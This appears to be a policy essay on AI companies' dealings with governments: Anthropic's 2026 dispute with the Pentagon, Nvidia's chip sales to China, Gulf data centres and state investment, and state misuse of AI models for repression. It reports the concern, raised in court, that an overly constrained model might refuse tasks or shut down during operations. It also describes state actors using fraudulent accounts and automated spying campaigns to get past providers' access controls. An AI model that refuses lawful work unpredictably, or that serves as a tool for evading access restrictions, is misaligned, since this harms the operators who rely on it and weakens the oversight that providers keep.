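When the law doesn't settle a question, someone still has to, and there are good reasons not to want that person to be a technology executive. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend Starlink, his satellite internet service, to occupied Crimea so that its sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. People disagree about whether he was right, but a businessman whom no Ukrainian or American had elected was able to decide whether an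 attack in a defensive war could go ahead.

The strongest form of the mandate argument is that voters can remove a defence minister who makes a terrible decision, but not the head of a satellite company. A private veto also depends on who happens to own the company. People who are glad when a firm refuses to help with surveillance might object if a firm refused to serve the agencies that enforce tax or pollution laws. Such refusals could matter more when governments rely on a few suppliers for essential technology.

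Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took this position in early 2026, during a dispute between the American military and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. He said that governments are supposed to be more powerful than private companies, and that companies should not give up on the democratic process because they dislike whoever is in office.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the company won an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed many uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)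 gives the fullest account of what followed.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

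Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and that they would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

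Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He formally designated the company a supply chain risk a few days later.

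The Pentagon had practical concerns as well as constitutional ones. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also said that its leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander could hardly be expected to wait for the company's answer during an attack. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, had already found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude would not answer some of its questions, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

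The court record weakens the claim about sabotage. Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it, and that its two restrictions existed only in the contract. On 4 March, a day after the date on the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here", an odd message to send to a company suspected of sabotage.

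### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled almost entirely for the company. She found that the government had punished it for criticising official policy, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair hearing. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. She also stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, but it could not retaliate against Anthropic for speaking out by trying to stop other companies from dealing with it.

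On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A model can refuse a task because of its training, so this worry applies even if Anthropic has no secret off switch.

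The judges disagreed most sharply about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The law refers to people who sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority read "manipulate" to mean control skilfully, so the risk depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had hostile and deceptive acts in mind. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk by enforcing a contract term that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

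Henderson's objection is strong. A supplier that states its limits openly before signing lets the customer go elsewhere, which is the opposite of what a saboteur does. Under the majority's reading, the government can punish a supplier for being open about its limits.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still going on in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argues the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major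 cases since 2018.

### The critics of each side

Anthropic's critics think it was trying to control how the military fights. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said in April, when the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026) makes the point more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" should not end a court's review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential technology taking the business and then keeping control over lawful military uses.

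The Pentagon's critics included people with no obvious interest in helping Anthropic. Retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services filed a brief supporting the company in Washington, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. Altman also opposed the designation, although he thought companies should defer to elected governments. OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was a competitor who had just lost a customer, which is a reason to discount his verdict somewhat, but it is fair to ask how much a safeguard protects if the customer decides when it applies.

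### Declining business and holding a veto

Thayer's distinction helps separate two things that are both called a "veto". A company that declines a contract leaves the government free to buy from someone else, but one that sells an essential system and then controls it during a war may leave the government with no alternative when it needs one. Musk's decision about Crimea was close to a real veto, because Ukraine had no substitute for Starlink. Anthropic's restrictions were a much weaker form of control. By Hegseth's own account, the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and Anthropic had announced its conditions in advance and could not switch Claude off.

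The two common arguments against refusing to supply, that it is pointless and that it threatens democracy, are therefore probably not both true of the same refusal. If another supplier is ready to step in, the refusal achieves less but doesn't block public policy. A refusal by the only possible supplier may prevent a great deal of harm, but it also gives a private company real power over that policy.

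If a supplier's refusal gives it a true veto over the government, a democracy can deal with that by passing a law. Congress passed the Defense Production Act to let the government compel supply in some circumstances. If the government used the act openly, legal limits would apply and the supplier could go to court. This is better than relying on every supplier to give way voluntarily, because legislators can debate when compulsion is justified.

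Limiting a government to "all lawful uses" also offers limited protection, because the government often decides for itself what the law allows. For years American phone companies gave the National Security Agency bulk records of their customers' calls, under orders from a secret court. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. While the programme was secret, a company that asked only whether it was lawful would have got the wrong answer from the government, and no outsider could have corrected it.

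The argument from elections is especially awkward to apply to surveillance. Voters can hold a government to account only if they can organise, talk to journalists and support the opposition without fear. Officials who can watch everyone who does these things can weaken the next election, and their having been elected is a poor reason to let them. The argument is stronger for autonomous weapons. The main question there is whether the technology is reliable enough, and generals may know more than a supplier about the alternatives, but Anthropic was better placed than anyone to know how its own model fails.

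### Customers whom nobody elected

The argument that companies should defer to a government because it has a mandate from voters applies to an elected government buying for its own armed forces. It doesn't apply to an authoritarian interior ministry, because it depends on voters being able to remove the people who decide. The minister is as unelected as a company executive and much harder to remove. If a company defers to him because he holds office, it is deferring only to his power, which democratic theory gives it no reason to do.

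A defender could argue instead that the company's home government should decide, which is more plausible because that government may well be elected. An elected government has a mandate to make foreign policy, and a company should obey when it bans a sale, even to a customer the company likes. But the mandate comes from voters at home and covers only their own country's companies and armed forces. The protesters abroad whom the software will help to jail have not consented, and they have no vote that counts in either country.

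The argument applies equally to selling and to refusing to sell. If it is wrong for unelected executives to affect another country's politics by withholding police software, it is hard to see why they would have a mandate to do so by supplying it. Applied consistently, the argument would require executives to get government instructions before doing either. No government could give instructions on every sale, and few executives who use the argument are asking for them.

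### What permission to sell means

The home government usually says nothing or grants a licence. Permission removes an objection to the sale but does not supply a reason for it, just as a liquor licence allows a barman to sell whisky but does not oblige him to serve a man who is about to drive. Officials who license an export consider whether it would break a treaty, arm an enemy or embarrass the government, but they do not certify that the company would be right to sell.

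Elected governments can stop companies from refusing business when they want to. American law, for example, forbids companies to join foreign boycotts that the United States does not support, a rule Congress aimed mainly at the Arab League's boycott of Israel. A company that breaks this rule is defying a democratic decision, but where no such rule exists, the legislature has left companies free to turn down a customer.

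A government's permission can be some evidence that a sale is justified. A government that has looked closely at the customer may know from its diplomats that the interior ministry is reforming, or that a rival faction in the police would misuse a worse system. The company should take this into account, but it should also ask whether officials examined the buyer's conduct, because they approve many exports without doing so. The government may also want the sale for reasons, such as jobs or an oil deal, that do nothing for the people under surveillance.

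Suppose a European company asks its national authority about the face-matching software and honestly describes the ministry's record. If the authority refuses a licence, the company may not sell. If the authority replies that the product falls outside the regulation, the company may legally sell, but it still knows that the ministry jails protesters.

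## Selling AI abroad: chips, data centres, models and investment

Besides selling software to the police, an AI company can do business with an authoritarian country in four main ways. It can sell AI chips, help build data centres there, sell access to its models, or sell shares in itself to the state's investment funds. The seller's control after the deal varies. A chip keeps working even if its maker later regrets the sale, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer in minutes.

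### Nvidia's licence to sell to China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, made weaker versions that complied, and the US government tightened the rules again. In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Fortune (2025). After months of lobbying by Huang and a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best.

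The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had presumed that they would refuse such licences, and now they would consider each application on its merits if it met certain conditions:

- The chip had to fall below a performance ceiling and already be on sale in the United States.
- Exports could not delay American orders, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number sent to American customers.
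- An independent American laboratory had to test samples before export.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers, and the exporter had to list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

These conditions protect American supply and security. They do not require anyone to check whether a buyer helps police find dissidents, although other rules still restrict sales to firms the US government has blacklisted over Xinjiang.

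The American government also takes a share. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays a 25% tariff, and then on to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, so the tariff could have raised up to about $600 million. A government that earns money from a sale judges it less impartially, so its permission is weaker evidence that the sale is justified.

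Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But Beijing wanted its companies to depend less on American technology, so it restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each.

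### The halt

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. She had replaced Jensen Huang five days earlier. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers his resignation, which has no bearing on whether his arguments for selling to China were sound.

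Nvidia may have given up little by halting H200 chip sales to China, because Beijing was already turning most of the chips away. The company also had political reasons to be careful, so the halt should not be counted as a moral refusal. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia created a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

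Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chairman, Harvey Jones, as saying the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". A chairman who says this is no longer claiming that the chip business is separate from politics, and he could hardly do so while two governments decide how many chips his company may deliver. He did not say, however, that Nvidia should make political judgments of its own.

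### Renting chips outside China

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent them in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department filed a rule to restrict these rentals, and it took effect three days later. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to data centres that serve companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply these companies with a significant amount of computing power. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its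 owner or operator must get the licence. Centres that already serve them must get one within 90 days to continue doing so. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think the risk of diversion is high.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a score based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. Each of the Chinese internet companies that directly obtained 10,000 H200s has about thirteen times that amount.

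The rule is a kind of use test, but its drafters worry about military uses. They list new weapons, disinformation, cyber-espionage and the theft of algorithms, but not police surveillance. They also exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those that social media companies use to choose what people see, because these "do not pose the same national security threat". That may be true for Americans, but in China a recommender system can also bury posts that the government dislikes.

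### Should America concede the Chinese market?

Huang made his fullest case for selling to China in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that selling chips there serves the United States, not that chips are neutral goods. About half of the world's AI developers are in China, he said, and America benefits if they build on American technology. If they build on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, AI models around the world may come to run best on Chinese hardware. He also argued that refusing to sell would not prevent China from developing advanced AI. He said it has talented researchers, factories that can make older kinds of chips in large numbers, and plenty of cheap electricity, so it can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

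Patel replied that Chinese AI companies say they lack computing power. He cited estimates that China can produce about a tenth as much as the United States, and said that Huawei's 910C chip has a third to half of the H200's performance. More computing power would let Chinese companies train better models and run more copies of them, including models that find security flaws in software. If American companies develop a dangerous ability like this first, they have time to fix the flaws before others can exploit them.

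He also doubted that selling chips would keep China dependent on them. Tesla and Apple sold excellent cars and phones in China for years, and Chinese companies still learned to compete. Huang answered that people can change cars easily but find it hard to leave a computing system that their software depends on. Patel pointed out that Anthropic already runs its models on three different kinds of chip. Huang said this takes a lot of work, which is true, but the largest Chinese companies also have the resources to do it.

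Beijing's behaviour since then counts against Huang on this point. When American law allowed the H200 into China, the Chinese government held back most of the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better American ones. Selling a better product will not lock in a government that is willing to use worse chips to gain independence. Chinese policy, as well as American policy, also contributed to Nvidia's loss of the market.

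Patel thought Huang was being inconsistent in claiming both that Nvidia would win in China because its chips are better and that China would develop the same AI without them. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have. Both claims can be true only if Chinese chips are nearly as useful in practice. In the replaceability model, a replacement is almost certain, and the dispute is over how much worse it would be.

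How much a refusal to sell chips would slow Chinese companies depends mainly on how many chips China can make. Huang said Huawei had shipped "millions" of them. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from China. If that is right, Chinese companies went to considerable trouble to get American chips when they could have used Huawei's, so the difference between the two probably matters to them. In that case, a refusal would slow them down for some years but not stop them.

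Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* treats Huang as an executive "talking his agenda and book". The warning about his commercial interest is fair, but it also applies to opponents of selling chips to China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that selling AI chips to China is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and gains if they are short of chips. Amodei's comparison is also strained, because a nuclear weapon has one use, while a cloud company such as Alibaba will use most of its chips for shopping, translation and other harmless work. Patel's comparison with enriched uranium is better, because uranium can also fuel a power station.

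The debate over selling H200 chips to China is mostly about the balance of power between China and the United States. It rarely considers Chinese protesters, and the case for a ban is less clear if the aim is to protect them. Police can match faces using much weaker chips, including Chinese ones, so withholding the best chips would do little to stop them from identifying people on city cameras. It might do more to slow the development of models that can read millions of messages.

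Under the separation claim, Nvidia may sell whatever both governments allow. Huang's argument resembles the case for engagement, but he wanted to influence which technology China uses and did not claim that chips would make its government less repressive. The human-rights standard would require Nvidia to ask what the ten approved buyers do for the police and to write limits on resale into its contracts. These steps would be useful before delivery but hard to enforce afterwards. The case for refusing to sell is stronger for a customer known to supply the police than for Chinese companies in general, unless the main concern is military.

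### Stargate UAE and Humain

In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a plan for an AI campus near Abu Dhabi. Its best-known part is Stargate UAE, a computing cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, with chips from Nvidia. The cluster would use one gigawatt of the campus's planned five, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. At full size the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

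Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company. In November 2025 Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre.

Both countries gain computing power that few others have. Peng Xiao, who runs G42, wants to sell AI services abroad, much as the UAE has sold oil. The Emirati government can also use the computing power for state purposes. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the president's brother and national security adviser, so a company that deals with G42 is dealing with someone who oversees the intelligence services. The state has held Ahmed Mansoor, a well-known human rights activist, in prison since 2017.

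The American government controls these projects partly through the licences that some countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, need for advanced chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 had set a precedent for such conditions. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and the American and UAE governments supported a binding security agreement.

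These safeguards mainly keep the technology away from China and do much less to protect Emirati dissidents. An inspector could confirm that every chip is still in its rack and that no Chinese company is renting any of them, and still not know whether the Emirati police are using them to search through phone records.

### Democratic hands and foreign soil

Supporters of the Gulf projects argue that they keep AI in democratic hands. The Gulf states have the money and energy to build data centres whatever America does. If American companies refuse to take part, Huawei could supply the chips and Chinese companies the models. American operators can set the rules for who uses a data centre, and the host has a reason to follow them as long as it wants more chips. Stargate UAE was the first project in OpenAI's programme to spread what it calls "democratic AI", which it said included preventing governments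 from using AI to amass control.

The argument about China has some merit. A data centre that OpenAI runs under an American licence is probably less dangerous to the United States than one that runs on Huawei's chips. But the argument depends on Huawei being able to supply an alternative on the same scale, and Patel's doubts about how many chips Huawei can make apply here too. "Democratic" is also too strong a word. American companies can keep the technology aligned with a democratic alliance, but hosting it will not make the UAE a democracy, and the country's people have no vote on how their government uses its share.

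The main objection is that nobody can recall hardware once it is on foreign soil. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch and should never have one, because hackers could find and exploit it. If relations broke down, the UAE could take over the data centres, as Russia took over Danone's and Carlsberg's local businesses. It would then keep chips worth billions of dollars, and perhaps copies of any models stored on them.

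The American side would still have some power. Chips break down, software needs updates, and newer chips make old ones less valuable within a few years. A government that seized a data centre would lose its supplier and frighten off other investors. The host therefore has good reason to keep to the agreement while it depends on the next delivery, but it would have much less reason once it had enough computing power. The companies' position also weakens with time because they cannot take what they have built with them, which is the reason researchers give for why oil companies' threats to leave are weak. But G42 bears much of the cost of construction, which makes it easier for OpenAI to leave than for an oil company.

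A government can misuse a foreign company's systems without seizing them, by recruiting the company's employees. In 2014 and 2015 Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees, at least one of whom looked up the private details of thousands of accounts, including those of the kingdom's critics. Both men worked in the United States. A company with hundreds of staff in the Gulf would have more people the local security services could pay or threaten.

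War is another risk. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UAE decided to replace its single ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with smaller, hardened sites across the country after Iran named the campus as a target. This may protect the chips from missiles, but it also means inspectors have more sites to visit.

OpenAI's business in Abu Dhabi now goes beyond the data centre. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports agreements in November with the emirate's government, state investors and energy companies. Some of this work could be routine, such as helping people renew a driving licence. The human-rights standard would require OpenAI to distinguish between departments, keep the police and intelligence services out unless it can check what they do, and publish enough of the terms for others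 to judge them. An advocate of engagement could accept the same terms, and would have to show that the terms had changed something. A defender of refusal would build the centre elsewhere, arguing that the host can rewrite any terms once the chips are running.

### Countries and owners that AI companies exclude

Most customers use AI models over the internet, and the models run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all left China, Russia, Iran and North Korea off their lists of supported countries but included Saudi Arabia and the UAE. A company that refused every authoritarian country would exclude many more. The lists follow American sanctions, foreign regulation and rivalry with China at least as closely as they follow the form of government.

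OpenAI began actively blocking Chinese developers' access to its models in July 2024. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu immediately offered those developers discounts to switch. Microsoft, however, continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible business customers in China through its own cloud.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries such as China. Before that, a Chinese company could use Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. The main reasons Anthropic gave were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that a company could use Claude's answers to train a competing model. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of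 millions of dollars.

The first reason is about what a government can force a company to do, and it would also apply to an Emirati state company. Acting on the second protects Anthropic's business as well as American security. Neither reason makes the policy wrong, but together they explain why the policy is stricter with a private Chinese games studio than with a Saudi ministry. A company that wanted to protect people from their own governments would look more closely at the ministry than at the studio.

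Determined users can also get around exclusions of this kind by giving a false address or buying access from a reseller. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exclusion makes access harder and gives the provider grounds to close an account, but it does not keep out a well-funded state.

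### AI in repression across borders

Transnational repression is the term researchers use when governments silence exiles and critics in other countries. It used to require many people who could write fluent English or German, study a target's life and run fake accounts. A language model can do much of this work. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, October 2026) urged the leading AI companies to help curb this misuse of American technology.

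Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own reports on accounts they have closed. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users said the tool sent Chinese authorities reports about protests in Western countries. That October, OpenAI described another user who wanted help with a proposal for a system to track the movements of "high-risk" Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. OpenAI did not establish that anyone had built the system.

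A third OpenAI report, from February 2026, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a large campaign against critics abroad. According to the user's reports, operators had posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident and had forged court documents to get a critic's account taken down. ChatGPT refused to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user later returned with a progress report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

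Google also reported in November 2025 that hackers working for the Iranian government had tried to use its Gemini model to build a tool for searching personal data. The tool was meant to link phone numbers to their owners, follow a person's travel and list people who had something in common. Google disabled the accounts. In the same month Anthropic said it had banned accounts that a Chinese state group had used to automate a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The campaign targeted companies and governments, so it was not clearly repression, but it ran on a service that China's government was not supposed to be able to use.

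These reports are biased because a company can describe only the misuse it has noticed, and they omit how many accounts went undetected and how many dissidents were harmed. They do show that a company running a model on its own servers can sometimes see what a government is trying to do, which the maker of a chip or a hard drive cannot. Such monitoring also reduces privacy, since the same company could read a dissident's questions. A sensible rule would let staff investigate signs of serious abuse but forbid them to hand over users' conversations to an authoritarian government on request.

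### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and modify it. The developer cannot see what users do with it or take it back.

OpenAI thought that the monitoring tool in its February 2025 report ran on a version of Llama, a model that the American company Meta had published. Reuters had reported three months earlier that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version of Llama for intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could do little more than say that the researchers had no permission.

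Countries that a company excludes from its online service can therefore still use any model whose weights it has published. Google has released its Gemma models this way, and in August 2025 OpenAI did the same with two models, under a licence that lets almost anyone use them for almost anything. Anthropic has kept Claude's weights private, which makes its exclusions more consistent but also suits its business. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest downloadable models, so the interior ministry would still have a model to use even if every American company refused.

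If AI companies refused to serve the ministry online, it would lose only the advantage that the best private model has over the best one it can download. That advantage may be large for hacking and small for translating threats. Refusing would also make abuse harder to detect, because companies can't see what a government does with a model it runs itself. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Chinese dissidents only because one of the people involved was careless enough to use ChatGPT.

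That does not justify serving the police in order to monitor them, because a company that knowingly kept such a customer would be helping with the abuse. Open publication also has benefits, including for dissidents. An activist can run a downloaded model without telling any company what she is asking, and a small country can use one without depending on the United States or China. Under the human-rights standard, a developer should test what a model can do for a secret police force before releasing it, because release is the last decision the developer fully controls.

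### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Advanced AI costs so much to build that few investors can fund it, and several of those that can are the sovereign wealth funds of Gulf monarchies. In a message to staff that WIRED obtained in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier of AI would be much harder without that money. He also wrote that never letting a bad person profit from the company was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

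Amodei had said that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly to prevent human rights abuses in authoritarian countries. Anthropic had also ruled out Saudi investment in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in the company. However, an Abu Dhabi state fund bought a large part of that stake.

In the memo he distinguished between taking capital and building infrastructure. He opposed large data centres in the Gulf because they would put part of the AI supply chain under the control of authoritarian governments, which could use it for military power or as leverage over democracies. He argued that an investor with a small share and no say in the company gets only money. He accepted that the hope of future investment could give the funds some soft power, and said Anthropic should take only the money it could get without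 agreeing to other demands.

The distinction is valid but limited. A fund that owns shares in Anthropic cannot use them to identify a protester or seize the company's computers in America. But the money the fund makes is also useful to its government. Qatar's fund took part in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, which valued the company at $183 billion. A February 2026 round, which the Abu Dhabi fund MGX helped to lead, valued it at $380 billion, nearly doubling the paper value of Qatar's stake.

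Critics called the decision hypocritical. Amodei answered that it is consistent for a company to argue that nobody should do something and then reluctantly do it when everyone else does. That is true of some rules, such as a pollution tax, which a factory owner can campaign for without first shutting his own factory. Amodei's argument is less convincing when the act is wrong in itself, and his phrase about dictators suggests that he did not think the decision was morally neutral.

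Amodei's reasoning depends on replaceability in two ways. The funds could invest in Anthropic's rivals instead and earn similar returns, so turning them away would deny the dictators little. Anthropic would also lose ground to those rivals, and its leaders believe the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Every leading AI company can believe the same about itself, and each then has a reason to accept one more condition than it would have liked. This danger remains even though Amodei, to his credit, recognised it in the memo.

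Other companies deserve the same scrutiny. OpenAI took money from MGX in 2024, before Anthropic sought it, and regional funds have reportedly discussed joining a new round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI is also helping to build in Abu Dhabi, so the government there is its investor, landlord and customer. xAI has taken Saudi and Qatari money and planned a data centre with Humain. These companies made fewer public statements against authoritarian governments than Anthropic did, so they are less open to a charge of inconsistency, but they are just as responsible for what they do.

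Leif Wenar's argument about stolen oil applies more directly to these investments than to police contracts, because much of the funds' money comes from oil sold without a free vote by the country's citizens. Someone who accepts his argument would have a reason to refuse the money even if the investor asked for nothing. The human-rights standard applies less clearly, because it mainly concerns harm that a company's own business causes or is linked to. It would become relevant if an investor asked for a favour, such as an exception to the ban on surveillance.

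A company that takes money from state funds can make its promises about them harder to abandon by publishing them, so that others can check whether it keeps them. It could disclose how much each fund owns, give the funds no votes, board seats or private information, and say in advance which requests would make it stop taking their money. Anthropic held out against the Pentagon over two written restrictions on the use of Claude, but a company could much more easily forget an internal message about standing firm with investors.

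### Comparing the transactions

A company that trades in several of these ways should judge each one separately, because control over one does not give it control over another. The ratings below are rough and could be different for particular customers.

| Transaction | Can the seller watch it or withdraw it? | How easily could the buyer replace it? | How close is it to abuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
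| Advanced chips | Hardly at all after delivery, except by withholding support and new chips | Slowly, and with weaker chips, if Chinese factories can make enough | Usually distant, but closer if the buyer supplies the police |
| Data centre in the country | Partly, while the company runs it and the host respects the contract | With difficulty at this scale | Depends on the tenants; very close if the security services are among them |
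| Model on the company's own servers | Yes, though users can disguise themselves | Easily for simple tasks, less easily for the hardest ones | Can be very close, as when an official plans the harassment of an exile |
| Model with downloadable weights | No | Easily, because other developers publish similar models | Can be just as close, but the developer will seldom know |
| Shares sold to a state fund | The company knows who owns them, but cannot easily take them back or control how the fund spends its profits | Easily, because the fund can invest in a rival | Distant, unless the investor gains influence over the company's decisions |
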